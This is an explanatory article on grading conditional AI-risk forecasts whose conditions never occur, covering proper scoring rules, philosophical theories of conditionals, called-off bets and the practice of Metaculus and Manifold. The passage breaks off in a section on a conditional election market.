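# How to score if-then AI forecasts when the condition never occurs

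## What is an if-then forecast, and how can it end without a test?

An if-then forecast gives the probability that, if one event happens, another will follow by some date. For example, "If the central bank raises interest rates in March, house prices will probably fall by December." The "if" part is the condition, which logicians call the antecedent, and the "then" part is the outcome. They are usually shortened to X and Y. People who argue about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) make many such forecasts.

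Such a forecast goes untested if its condition never occurs. If the bank leaves rates alone, people can observe what house prices do, but not what they would have done after a rise. The forecaster made a definite claim, but it has neither succeeded nor failed. The scorer must then decide whether to cancel the forecast, credit it, grade it on other evidence, or penalize the forecaster for naming a condition that didn't occur.

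An if-then forecast is a judgment that may turn out to be good or bad. It differs from an if-then pledge, which a developer can keep or break. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes such pledges, under which certain safeguards must be in place if an AI model has a certain capability.

### Why claims about AI take this form

The AI outcomes that worry people most have no past record to forecast from, whereas an insurer can price house fires from past fires. In *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, the forecaster Molly (2025) ranks disruptive technologies as the least predictable category, where history gives limited guidance and experts disagree about causes as well as probabilities. The feared outcomes may also be decades away. People therefore name nearer events that would change their minds.

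McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, turned this habit into a procedure. They asked 21 experts and three "superforecasters" (people with an outstanding record at general forecasting) how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, and which earlier events would significantly shift that estimate. From the answers they wrote 75 questions with exact criteria. One resolves "yes" if, by 2030, AI systems in some country keep at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, or do one of several comparable things. An event named in advance as evidence about a larger or later outcome is called a signpost, or indicator. It fires when it meets its stated criteria before its deadline. Forecasters also call a question a crux if its answer would change someone's view on a larger dispute. Cruxes matter in the Forecasting Research Institute's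 *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, which brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger.

Two studies give examples of if-then forecasts. For METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), 18 forecasters estimated the probability that AI progress would speed up more than threefold if AI matched top human researchers on AI research tasks by 2027. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert estimated a 0.3% yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test.

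### The parts

A complete if-then forecast has six parts: a condition, a deadline for the condition, an outcome, a deadline for the outcome, a resolver, and a stated probability. Everyday claims usually lack at least two of them.

The condition and the outcome both need criteria that leave little to argue about afterwards. McCaslin and colleagues call writing these criteria operationalization. For example, "major progress in interpretability by 2030" (the study of what goes on inside AI models) is too vague to use as either until someone specifies what counts as major.

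The condition needs a deadline, because without one it can never fail and the forecaster can wait forever. The outcome's deadline may be a calendar date or a period that starts when the condition occurs, such as "within a year". If it is a period, the forecast also needs to say when that period starts if the condition never occurs. Otherwise it is unclear what would count as the outcome happening without the condition.

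The resolver is the person or body that rules on what happened. On Metaculus, a large online forecasting platform, only administrators resolve questions, though they delegate some important ones to a Resolution Council. The platform compares the written criteria to a legal contract. AI forecasts often make the resolver's job difficult. For example, the threefold speed-up in the METR survey depends on when two models built with different algorithms count as performing equally well, and the survey leaves that judgment to a "theoretical" panel of experts.

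The last part of an if-then forecast is the probability. A forecaster who says only "Y will follow" could be 60% sure or 99% sure, and a grader should treat those two cases differently if Y does not follow.

### How the forecast can end

A forecast ends in one of four ways once both deadlines have passed and the resolver has ruled. Two other states can delay it before then.

| State | Condition X | Outcome Y | What becomes of "if X, then Y" |
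|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | Fires | Happens | Events test it, and a high probability scores well |
| X without Y | Fires | Does not happen | Events test it, and a high probability scores badly |
| Y without X | Does not fire | Happens | No direct test: Y came about without the condition |
| Neither | Does not fire | Does not happen | No direct test |
| Still pending | At least one of the two is undecided | At least one of the two is undecided | Too early for a final grade |
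| Disputed firing | People disagree on whether it met the criteria | Any | Nobody can yet say which ending applies |

The biosecurity forecast is pending because its condition has been met but its outcome concerns epidemics in 2028. Most participants expected AI to reach the virologists' level only after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. A forecast can also be pending when X's deadline has passed without X happening and Y's deadline is still to come. A grader who cancels every forecast with an unmet condition can cancel it then, but one who wants to know whether Y happened anyway has to wait.

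Disputes arise when the evidence is incomplete or the wording is loose. The same study's second condition was strong AI performance on long-form questions about biological threats. The institute says only that AI has "likely" met it, which is less definite than a forecaster scored on that condition would want.

Metaculus has two labels for questions it cannot score. It uses "Ambiguous" when the facts are unclear, for example when there is doubt about whether an if-then question's condition was met. It uses "Annulled" when the facts are clear but an assumption behind the question has failed, which includes if-then questions whose condition was not met. Some platforms mark annulled questions "N/A". An annulled forecast earns no score, and in a betting market, bettors get their stakes back.

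### Probabilities with an "if" in them

A stated probability measures how strongly someone believes something. Philosophers call this a credence or degree of belief, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* explains. A single event cannot show whether a 70% forecast was right, because the forecast allows for both outcomes. Out of a hundred such forecasts, about seventy should come true, and it takes a long series to tell whether the forecaster should have said 60% instead.

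A conditional probability, written P(Y|X), is the probability of Y on the supposition that X occurs. It is the chance of both together divided by the chance of X:

P(Y|X) = P(X and Y) / P(X)

Suppose X occurs in 20 of 100 equally likely futures, and Y also occurs in 14 of those 20. Then P(Y|X) is 14/20, or 0.7, regardless of whether Y occurs in any of the other 80.

Those are the numbers of Ana, one of two invented forecasters. Ana and Ben are both asking about the same AI danger. Their condition X is that a named outside evaluator publishes, by a set date, a finding that some AI model has a specified dangerous capability. Their outcome Y is a stated harm within a year of that finding or, if no finding comes, within a year of the set date. Each gives three probabilities:

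| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| P(X), the finding comes | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| P(Y\|X), harm if it comes | 0.7 | 0.95 |
| P(Y\|not X), harm if it does not | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The overall probability of harm follows from these three numbers. It is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.22 for Ana and 0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.1 = 0.117 for Ben. Working it out this way can change a forecaster's mind. Molly gives the example of an expert who starts with an offhand 10%, thinks through a related question, and finds that the pieces add up to 13%. Two people may also agree on the probability of X and the probability of Y but disagree about the link between them, which is why Metaculus (2023) began to ask for P(Y|X) and P(Y|not X) side by side.

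The same numbers fix how likely each forecaster thought each ending:

| Ending | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 0.14 | 0.019 |
| X without Y | 0.06 | 0.001 |
| Y without X | 0.08 | 0.098 |
| Neither | 0.72 | 0.882 |

Ana and Ben both thought the condition would most likely not occur, leaving their forecasts untested. Ana put the probability of that at 0.8 for her forecast of 0.7, and Ben put it at 0.98 for his forecast of 0.95.

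### Turning a forecast into a score

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated probability and the actual outcome into a number. The obvious rule, awarding forecasters the probability they gave to the right answer, is a bad one because it rewards exaggeration. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* shows this with a fair die. The chance of rolling a six is about 17%, and a forecaster who says so averages 0.72 points. A forecaster who knows this but says 5% averages 0.80.

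Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, wanted a score that would give forecasters no reason to play the system. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed squaring the gap between the stated probability and what happened, counting 1 for an event that occurred and 0 for one that did not. Lower is better. If the finding comes and harm follows, Ana's 0.7 gets (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If the finding comes and no harm follows, it gets (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. (Brier added up the squares for "rain" and "no rain", so that the original scale runs from 0 to 2. The version now common for yes-or-no questions takes only one of the two and runs from 0 to 1.)

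The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It is zero for a perfect forecast and negative otherwise, so higher is better. Ana's 0.7 gets ln 0.7, about −0.36, if there is harm and ln 0.3, about −1.20, if there is not. Ben's 0.95 would get about −0.05 and −3.00 respectively. The log score penalizes misplaced confidence heavily. According to Metaculus, moving from 99% to 99.9% raises a forecaster's score by 0.009 when the event occurs and lowers it by a further 2.3 when it does not. Anyone who gives 0% to something that then happens scores minus infinity.

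Both are proper scoring rules: under either, stating one's true probability gives the best expected score. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the idea back at least to 1952, and call a rule strictly proper when no other answer does equally well. For the Brier score a line of algebra is enough. Let p be what the forecaster believes and q what the forecaster says. The expected score is

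p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term does not depend on q, so the expected score is lowest when q equals p and the squared gap is zero. If Ana believes 0.7 and says 0.7, she expects a score of 0.21. If she says 0.9 to sound more decisive, she expects 0.25, which is worse.

This carries over to forecasts with a condition. *Dominating countably many forecasts* (2014), a mathematical paper on scoring rules, states as a "trivial result" that if one averages a strictly proper score over only the cases in which the condition holds, the true conditional probability is the unique best answer. A grader can therefore score Ana's 0.7 and Ben's 0.95 in the ordinary way if X occurs, but has nothing to average if it doesn't.

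Gneiting and Raftery point out that forecasters' scores are directly comparable only if they refer to exactly the same set of situations, because some things are easier to predict than others. If most of one forecaster's conditions occurred and most of another's did not, their scores will cover different sets of questions, even if both began with the same list.

### What have Ana and Ben earned?

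Now let both deadlines pass. The evaluator has published no such finding, and the harm has not occurred.

Some of Ana's and Ben's forecasts can be scored. Both gave harm a probability of 0.1 if no finding came, and each gets a Brier score of 0.01 for that because no harm occurred. Ben's probability of 0.02 for the finding itself was closer to what happened than Ana's 0.2. But they would have argued in public about the probability of harm if the finding came, which Ana put at 0.7 and Ben at 0.95, and those forecasts remain untested. If the finding had come and harm had followed, Ben would have had the better (lower) score, 0.0025 to Ana's 0.09. Without the harm, Ana would have done better, with 0.49 to Ben's 0.9025.

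Ben can say that he called the finding unlikely and was right. Ana can answer that he risked little by saying 0.95, since he himself put the chance of anyone ever checking it at one in fifty. The grader has to decide what to record for each of them.

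## Is an if-then forecast right, wrong or void when the condition fails?

How to grade such a forecast depends partly on what a speaker claims by saying "if", which philosophers have disputed since antiquity. Three of their accounts imply different grades. On the first, Ana and Ben are right because the finding never came. On the second, they claimed nothing that anyone can grade. On the third, they are right or wrong about what would have happened if the finding had come, which nobody observed.

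### Right by default

Logic textbooks treat "if X, then Y" as false when X happens without Y, and as true in every other case. This reading, called the material conditional, is equivalent to "either X will not happen, or Y will". *De Finettian Logics of Indicative Conditionals Part I* (Égré, Rossi and Sprenger, 2020) traces it to the ancient Greek logician Philo of Megara and counts Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, two founders of modern logic, among its supporters.

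On this reading, Ana's and Ben's claims became true when the deadline passed without a finding, and the grader should mark both correct. But that was always the likely result. The probability that such a claim is true is

P(not X) + P(X) × P(Y|X)

This comes to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.94 for Ana and 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.999 for Ben. Most of Ana's 0.94 comes from her doubt that the evaluator would find anything. By her numbers, the opposite claim, that no harm will follow if the finding comes, had a probability of 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.86. Both claims are true if no finding comes, so the grader would also have to mark the opposite claim correct.

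Anyone can build an excellent record under this rule by choosing conditions that are very unlikely to occur, as in "If an AI model wins a seat in the French parliament by Friday, the price of copper will triple." If a forecaster makes a hundred such claims, each with a 1% chance that the condition occurs and an outcome that never follows, they can expect 99 to be scored correct. Ana, who is trying to say something useful, can expect only 94 correct out of a hundred claims like hers.

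Asking for a probability doesn't help. Suppose the grader counts an unmet condition as a success and applies the Brier score. Ana's honest 0.7 then has an expected score of 0.114, which she could cut to about 0.056 by reporting 0.94. The rule is still proper, but for the probability of "no finding, or harm" rather than the probability of harm given a finding, which she was asked for.

The material reading has serious defenders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001) gives the main argument for it. Someone who knows only that at least one of two balls in a bag is red can conclude that if the first is not red, the second is. They have ruled out only the possibility that neither ball is red, and that is enough for the conclusion, just as it would be if "if" were the material conditional. Van Inwagen (2022) argues that the title of his paper, *If New York Is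 Not in the United States, It's in California*, is true, and that if his argument works, so is every if-then statement with a false condition.

Timothy Williamson, another defender, concedes that people don't normally judge if-then claims this way, but he thinks the material conditional makes the best sense of their practice as a whole. In one of his examples, a nuclear plant has a detector with several warning lights. When the detector works, the lights are red if the core is overheating and green if it isn't. When it is broken, each light is red or green at random. One engineer sees a red light and reports that if the detector is working, the core is overheating. Another sees a green light and reports that if the detector is working, the core is not overheating. Both have reasoned well. A controller who trusts both reports can't believe that a working detector would mean both things. But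 if he reads the reports as material conditionals, he can combine them and usefully infer that the detector is broken. Still, a grader who used the same reading would mark both engineers right because the detector was broken.

The material reading does worse when people are unsure whether the condition will occur. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes travelers who think, the night before a trip, that there is a 50% chance of snow and a 20% chance that the road will be impassable if it snows. On the material reading, "if it snows, the road will be impassable" has a probability of 0.6. If the chance of snow then falls to 25%, the probability of the claim rises to 0.8, although nobody has learned anything about the road. This defect is decisive for a grader, whatever the merits of the material conditional as an account of English, because the grade would mainly measure how unlikely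 the condition was.

### Void

When a form asks, "If you have children, how many children do you have?", a childless person writes "not applicable" because the question has lapsed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that they may not write "17", even though "if I have children, I have 17" is true of any childless person when read as a material conditional.

The American philosopher W. V. Quine took a similar view, which he credited to Philip Rhinelander. On this view, someone who says "if X, then Y" asserts Y on condition that X is true. If X is false, the speaker is committed to neither Y nor its opposite. *The Logic of Conditional Assertions* (1983), a doctoral dissertation, describes the result "as if there had been no assertion".

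The Italian probability theorist Bruno de Finetti reached the same conclusion by thinking about bets. In a paper he presented in Paris in 1935, he treated "if X, then Y" as true if both occur, false if X occurs without Y, and null if X does not occur. He deliberately made no distinction in the null case between Y occurring and not occurring. Baratgin (2021), in *Discovering Early de Finetti Writings on Trivalent Theory of Conditionals*, explains the analogy with a bet on Y if X. The bettor wins when both occur, loses when X occurs without Y, and has the bet called off when X does not occur. Gilio (2022) describes two equivalent ways to run such a bet, in which the bettor either pays only once X has occurred or pays at the start and gets the money back if X does not occur.

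Ordinary speakers seem to share this view, at least when they can answer "neither". Égré and colleagues report an experiment in which Baratgin and others asked people to call if-then sentences "true", "false" or "neither". The experimenters varied whether each half of the sentence was clearly true, clearly false or uncertain. The answers fitted de Finetti's table better than rival three-valued tables and agreed closely with the betting interpretation.

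But "void" is an odd label for a good warning. Suppose someone says, "If you press that button there will be an explosion", and the listener leaves the button alone. On de Finetti's account the warning never became true, but that doesn't make it a bad warning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the speaker still expressed a belief about what pressing the button would do, and gave the listener a reason not to press it. Ana also expressed a belief when she said 0.7. Voiding her forecast means it isn't graded, but doesn't settle whether 0.7 was a sensible number.

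### Right or wrong about a world nobody saw

Someone who later opens the casing and finds the button wired to dynamite will want to say more than "void". The American philosopher Robert Stalnaker proposed a theory in 1968 that allows this. Suppose someone tells you, "If you touch that wire, you will get an electric shock", and you don't touch it. Under his theory, the claim is true if you get a shock in a possible world where you do touch the wire and which otherwise differs as little as possible from the actual one. So whether the claim is true depends on facts such as whether the wire was live and whether you were insulated.

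David Lewis, another American philosopher, held a similar theory for "would have" statements, which philosophers call counterfactuals, but Lewis (1976), in *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities*, notes that he thinks it wrong for ordinary "if" statements. Most people accept the ordinary statement "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did", but many of them reject the counterfactual "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have." The difference is much smaller for warnings about the future. Someone says that you will get hurt if you go into a building, you stay outside, and the roof falls in. That person can naturally say that you would have got hurt, and add "I told you so". Forecasters can do the same when their conditions fail.

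Graders can sometimes mark an if-then forecast right or wrong even though its condition never occurred, because other facts settle what would have happened. In an example by the philosopher Richard Bradley, exactly one of two urns contains a prize. Suppose you pick the left urn and win. The forecast "If you pick the right urn, you will win" was then wrong, even though nobody picked the right urn, and voiding it would discard a known answer.

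AI forecasts are seldom that simple. To grade Ana's on this reading, the grader has to decide how the world would have differed if the evaluator had published its finding. AI models might have been more capable, or the evaluator might have applied a lower threshold to the same models. Harm is more likely in the first case, but Ana's forecast doesn't specify which case to assume.

An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that choosing the smallest change doesn't solve this. You are about to draw one of 100 straws. Ninety are 10 cm long, one is 11 cm and nine are 20 cm. How likely is it that if your straw is longer than 10 cm, it is shorter than 15 cm? The sensible answer is 10%, since only one of the ten longer straws is shorter than 15 cm. But if you draw a 10 cm straw, the smallest change that makes it longer turns it into the 11 cm one, so Stalnaker's theory seems to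 give 91%. A grader who imagined the nearest world in which an AI indicator fired would make the same mistake, because the indicator would only just have fired, while forecasts about what follows usually cover strong results as well as marginal ones.

### The Ramsey test

In 1929, the philosopher Frank Ramsey described how people judge an if-then claim before they know whether its condition will occur. He wrote that two people arguing about whether Y will happen if X does are adding X "hypothetically to their stock of knowledge" and arguing about Y on that basis. Philosophers now call this procedure the Ramsey test.

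To apply it, Ana supposes that the finding comes and asks how likely harm is, given everything else she believes. She ignores the futures without a finding, so her answer is P(Y|X), or 0.7. It stays at 0.7 however unlikely she thinks the finding is, as long as harm occurs in seven-tenths of the futures with a finding. Ramsey also thought that these degrees of belief become void if the condition turns out false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals* treats that remark as the main motivation for three-valued accounts such as de Finetti's.

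In the 1960s Ernest Adams built a logic of if-then statements on the idea that people should accept them to the degree P(Y|X). This encouraged the hope that "if X, then Y" states a fact about the world, and that P(Y|X) is the probability of that fact. If so, a grader who knew everything relevant could rule the statement true or false in all four endings, score Ana's 0.7 against that ruling, and never need to void the forecast.

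### Lewis's triviality result

Lewis proved in 1976 that no fact C has a probability equal to P(Y|X) for every reasonable set of beliefs, including the beliefs Ana would have after learning something new. His proof is short, and Ana's numbers can illustrate it.

1. Harm either happens or doesn't, so P(C) = P(C|Y) × P(Y) + P(C|not Y) × P(not Y).
2. Suppose Ana learns that harm happens. She is then sure of harm, so she is also sure of it on the supposition that the finding comes. By the assumption, C must now have a probability of 1. So P(C|Y) = 1.
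3. Suppose she learns instead that no harm happens. She is now sure that there is no harm even if the finding comes, and C must have a probability of 0. So P(C|not Y) = 0.
4. Putting these values into the first line gives P(C) = 1 × P(Y) + 0 × P(not Y) = P(Y).
5. But the assumption was that P(C) = P(Y|X). It follows that P(Y|X) = P(Y), which for Ana means that 0.7 = 0.22.

The two sides are equal only if the finding has no bearing on harm, in which case nobody would have chosen it as a signpost. Lewis called this a triviality result because the assumption holds only for trivial sets of beliefs, which can't spread probability over more than two mutually exclusive possibilities. Ana's beliefs aren't trivial in this sense, because they spread probability over four.

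Critics objected to the second and third steps. They said that nobody's evidence consists only of the fact that no harm happened, and that a reasonable person never becomes completely certain of anything. Lewis (1986) answered with two more proofs in *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities II*. One uses only realistic bodies of evidence, but requires them to form a finite set of mutually exclusive alternatives. The other uses evidence that raises a probability, but not to 1.

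He left open one possibility, that "if X, then Y" states a different fact for each set of beliefs. That may be useful in a theory of language, but a grader couldn't use it, because Ana and Ben would be stating different facts in the same words, and Ana's would change whenever she changed her mind.

Philosophers still disagree about how much the result proves. Fitelson (2019), in *How to model the probabilities of conditionals*, argues that it does not refute Adams, because it relies on an implausibly strong requirement of rationality that Lewis himself later gave up in other contexts. Alan Hájek, in *Triviality Pursuit*, reviews objections to Lewis's proofs and offers a new proof of his own. An older argument of Hájek's doesn't involve learning, and a fair die illustrates it. The probability that the die lands on six, if it lands above two, is 1/4. But any event that concerns only which face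 comes up has a probability of a whole number of sixths, which 1/4 is not, so no such event can be the fact that "if it lands above two, it lands on six" was supposed to state.

### What a single verdict would reward

A grader can see the practical problem without taking sides in that dispute. Everyone agrees that Ana's forecast is right if the finding comes and harm follows, and wrong if the finding comes and no harm follows. A grader who insists on a true-or-false verdict and looks only at X and Y has just four ways to mark the endings without a finding. Each of them turns the forecast into a forecast of something else, with its own probability:

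| When no finding comes, the grader marks the forecast | What the forecaster is then really forecasting | Ana's best report | Ben's best report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | No finding, or harm | 0.94 | 0.999 |
| Wrong | A finding and harm | 0.14 | 0.019 |
| Right only if harm happens anyway | Harm | 0.22 | 0.117 |
| Right only if no harm happens | Both or neither | 0.86 | 0.901 |
| Void | Harm, if the finding comes | 0.7 | 0.95 |

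Ana's best report is 0.7 and Ben's is 0.95 only if the forecast is voided when the condition fails. Under any other rule, a forecaster who wants a good score will report a different number from the one the question asked for. If the grader used more facts than X and Y, there would be more possible verdicts, and one might happen to match Ana's 0.7. But by Lewis's result, no verdict would match every forecaster's number and keep matching as they learned more.

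Those who hold that the two probabilities are equal have replied by changing what counts as a verdict or as an event. One reply uses de Finetti's three values. Égré and colleagues set aside the cases in which an if-then statement is void and measure how assertable it is by its chance of being true in the rest. Ana's forecast gets 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.06) = 0.7, as desired. Alberto Mura's *Probability and the Logic of de Finetti's Trievents* (2009) examines de Finetti's long-neglected paper in this light. The reply is good, but it relies on a third verdict, so it doesn't help a grader who wants only two.

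Three-valued logic also has trouble with pairs of forecasts. A mother promises her children the beach if it doesn't rain tomorrow and the cinema if it does. The children are 99% sure of each half. But one of the two conditions must be false, so under de Finetti's rules the whole promise can be false but never true, and its probability is zero. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues that the obvious fix, counting the pair as true when one half is true and the other void, gives wrong results in other cases. Metaculus asks for such pairs, but a grader can avoid the problem by scoring the two forecasts separately, so that exactly one counts.

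Conditional event algebra makes the other change. It keeps true and false but enlarges the idea of an event. In a version that Bas van Fraassen introduced in 1976, one imagines repeating the whole situation until the condition finally occurs, and then checks whether the outcome occurs with it. On Ana's numbers, the finding and harm come together on the first run with a probability of 0.14. There is a 0.8 chance of no finding on the first run, and then another 0.14 chance on the second, and so on. The total is

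0.14 + 0.8 × 0.14 + 0.8² × 0.14 + … = 0.14 / 0.2 = 0.7

The mathematics defines an event with the right probability, but if the first run has no finding, the grader could rule on that event only by watching history run again.

### Why voiding is proper, and how weakly

If the grader voids the forecast when X does not occur, the score counts only when X does. Let p be what the forecaster believes about Y given X, and let q be what the forecaster reports. Under the Brier score, the expected contribution to the forecaster's total is

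P(X) × [(q − p)² + p(1 − p)]

The part in square brackets is the expected score of an ordinary forecast. Voiding multiplies it by P(X), which doesn't depend on q, so the expected score is still lowest at q = p. The same holds for the log score and every other proper scoring rule, since multiplying all the expected scores by the same positive number doesn't change which report is best.

Voiding is strictly proper only if the forecaster gives the condition a positive probability, P(X). If the forecaster is certain that the condition won't occur, P(X) is zero and every report has the same expected score, so voiding is still proper but not strictly proper.

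The proof also assumes that the forecaster can't influence whether X occurs, and that a voided forecast gets the same credit whatever number the forecaster gave. Graders break the second assumption if they give partial credit for bold forecasts that go untested. They also need to leave voided forecasts out of the average. A zero is a perfect Brier score, so entering a zero for each void would reward people for picking conditions that don't occur. Ben believes his 0.95, so he expects a score of 0.0475 if the finding comes, but he would expect 0.00095 if voids counted as zeros.

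The trouble with voiding lies in the size of the incentive. A forecaster who believes p and reports q pays an expected Brier cost of P(X)(q − p)². Here is what it costs to report 0.9 when one believes 0.7, with the log score for comparison:

| Probability of the condition | Expected cost, Brier score | Expected cost, log score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.154 |
| 0.2 (Ana's estimate) | 0.008 | 0.031 |
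| 0.02 (Ben's estimate) | 0.0008 | 0.003 |

Given Ben's estimate, the expected penalty for the exaggeration is one-fiftieth of what it would be if the condition were certain to occur. The expected reward for careful work shrinks by the same factor, so a week of research that corrected an error of 0.2 would gain the forecaster 0.0008 points.

Small costs matter because forecasters care about other things too. Suppose that a more alarming number attracts attention, and that the forecaster values the attention at b Brier points for each full unit added to the probability. The best report is then

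q = p + b / (2 × P(X))

or 1, if the formula gives more than that. Let b be 0.02, so that moving from 0.7 to 0.8 brings attention worth only 0.002 points. With a condition that is certain to occur, someone who believes 0.7 will report 0.71. With a 20% condition, the best report is 0.75. With a 2% condition, it is 1. Ben may well believe his 0.95, but a grader who voids unmet conditions gives him very little reason to report a lower number if he doesn't. A joint score, which also covers whether the condition occurred, can add incentives that voiding leaves out.

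### Building a called-off bet

A bettor can put together a called-off bet from two ordinary ones, and doing so shows why its fair price is P(Y|X). Suppose one ticket pays 1 if the finding comes and harm follows. Ana thinks this has a probability of 0.14, so she regards 0.14 as a fair price. Another ticket pays 1 if the finding comes, whatever happens next, and its fair price is 0.20. Ana buys one ticket on "X and Y" for 0.14 and sells seven-tenths of a ticket on X, which brings in 0.7 × 0.20 = 0.14. The purchase and the sale cancel out, so she has spent nothing. When the deadlines pass, she receives or pays the following:

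| Ending | From the "X and Y" ticket | From the share of the X ticket she sold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | +1 | −0.7 | +0.3 |
| X without Y | 0 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| No X | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These are the gains and losses of someone who bets on harm at a price of 0.7 and gets a refund if there is no finding. The 0.7 is the ratio of the two ticket prices, 0.14 / 0.20, which matches the formula P(Y|X) = P(X and Y) / P(X).

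If Ana named any other price for the called-off bet, someone could exploit her. Suppose she still trades the two tickets at 0.14 and 0.20 but offers 0.9 for the called-off bet. An opponent sells her that bet for 0.9, sells her nine-tenths of a ticket on X for 0.18, and buys an "X and Y" ticket from her for 0.14. The opponent now holds 0.94. In every outcome, the opponent pays out 0.9 overall and keeps 0.04. If no finding comes, for example, the 0.9 is the refund on the called-off bet. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book, and de Finetti used the idea to argue that people's degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability.

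This discipline also weakens as the condition becomes less likely. If the two tickets cost 0.014 and 0.02, their ratio is still 0.7, but the opponent's guaranteed profit falls from 0.04 to 0.004. In a real market, fees and thin trading could easily eliminate that profit.

### How few grades remain

Voiding also leaves the grader with less evidence. Suppose a forecaster makes 20 independent if-then forecasts, each with a condition that has a 5% chance of occurring. On average, the grader will be able to score one. The chance of scoring none is 0.95^20, or about 36%, and the chance of scoring exactly one is about 38%, so roughly three times out of four the grader can score at most one. The grader would need 59 such forecasts for a 95% chance of scoring at least one.

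A single test can easily favor the worse forecaster. Suppose Ana is right that the chance of harm after a finding is 0.7. Her expected score is then better than Ben's, 0.21 to 0.2725, but his forecast of 0.95 will beat hers whenever harm follows, which is 70% of the time. Over five independent tests of forecasts like theirs, Ben stays ahead only if harm follows all five times, which has a probability of about 17%. But if each condition has a 5% chance of occurring, the grader would need 100 forecasts to expect five tests.

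The conditions in AI forecasts are also unlikely to be independent. Many concern new capabilities, and a general slowdown in AI progress could keep all of those from occurring. In the extreme case, 20 conditions with a 5% chance each would either all occur or all fail. The grader would still get one grade on average, but would have a 95% chance of getting none.

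## What happens when markets and platforms cancel bets on an unmet condition?

A forecaster whose conditions all fail can still have some forecasts scored on Metaculus, because its "conditional pairs" include one forecast for if the condition is met and another for if it isn't. In an example from Metaculus, forecasters estimated the chance that the market value of Alphabet, Google's parent company, would be below $1 trillion by 2025. They put it at 56% if Microsoft's search engine, Bing, had 5% of the search market by March 2024, and at 44% if it didn't.

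Metaculus scores only the forecast that matches what happened to the condition. If Bing fell short and Alphabet's value dropped anyway, the 44% forecast would get a Brier score of (0.44 − 1)² = 0.31, and the 56% forecast would get no score.

The second forecast can reveal something about the first when forecasters disagree about how much the condition matters. Suppose a third forecaster, Cleo, agrees with Ana that harm has a probability of 0.7 if the evaluator publishes its finding, but puts the probability at 0.6 if it doesn't. If the evaluator publishes no finding and no harm follows, Ana's 0.1 scores 0.01 and Cleo's 0.6 scores 0.36, which counts against Cleo's view that the finding makes little difference. But the second forecast doesn't help a grader choose between Ana and Ben, because they both said 0.1.

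When the condition is unlikely, the "if not" forecast is also close to an ordinary forecast of the outcome. Ben's probability of harm was 0.1 without a finding and 0.117 overall. Many such grades would show whether he can forecast harm, but they would give almost no evidence of whether he understands what the finding would imply about harm.

### Refunds on Manifold

Manifold is a prediction site where anyone can open a market and users bet with play money called mana. It used to offer called-off bets directly. Someone would open a market on "If X, will Y happen?" If X didn't happen, they would resolve the market "N/A" and the platform would undo every trade.

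Undoing trades is awkward if people have already taken their profits. Bailey (2025), in *Futarchy would be better with combinatorial markets*, gives the example of a trader who buys 100 shares at 50 cents, sells them at 75 cents, withdraws the money and spends the €25 profit. If the condition then fails, the platform has to get the €25 back. The alternative is to freeze everyone's profits until the condition is settled, which makes people less willing to trade.

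In 2024, while preparing to let users win real money, Manifold announced that creators would no longer be able to resolve markets N/A in ordinary cases. It wanted to stop traders from cashing out profits that a later refund would take back. According to the Manifold FAQ as of April 2026, N/A resolution is still limited to moderators and staff, and creators should not open markets that depend on it. When a market resolves N/A, traders get their stakes back and lose any profit from shares they sold earlier, even if that leaves them with a negative balance.

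Moderators mostly use N/A for badly written questions. Under Manifold's guidance, moderators use it as a last resort when the criteria are unclear, the creator doesn't respond and three moderators can't agree on a reading. Traders can also exploit refunds. A commenter in *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* describes traders who spot an ambiguity, bet on the reading that pays more, and plan to demand a refund if the creator rules against them, so that they either win or get their money back.

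A proposal on Manifold would replace the refund with a third kind of share, which pays out if the market resolves N/A. In its worked example, someone spends 100 mana on YES in a market that starts at 50%. A bettor who wants to keep the refund gets about 190 YES shares and 100 N/A shares, which return the 100 mana if the condition fails. A bettor who gives up the refund gets about 274 YES shares. Nobody has to undo any trades, and the price of N/A shares shows how likely traders think a cancellation is. But someone who buys only N/A shares has a reason to get the market canceled. In early 2025, traders gave the proposal a 7% chance of adoption by the end of the year, and a later copy of the Manifold market shows 5%. The 2026 FAQ still describes ordinary refunds.

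### A price that costs almost nothing to move

In 2024, a Manifold market offered bets on whether Kamala Harris would win the US presidential election, conditional on each possible running mate. Commentators soon cited it, including the writer Matt Yglesias, who used it to argue that Harris should do more to court Republicans who opposed Donald Trump.

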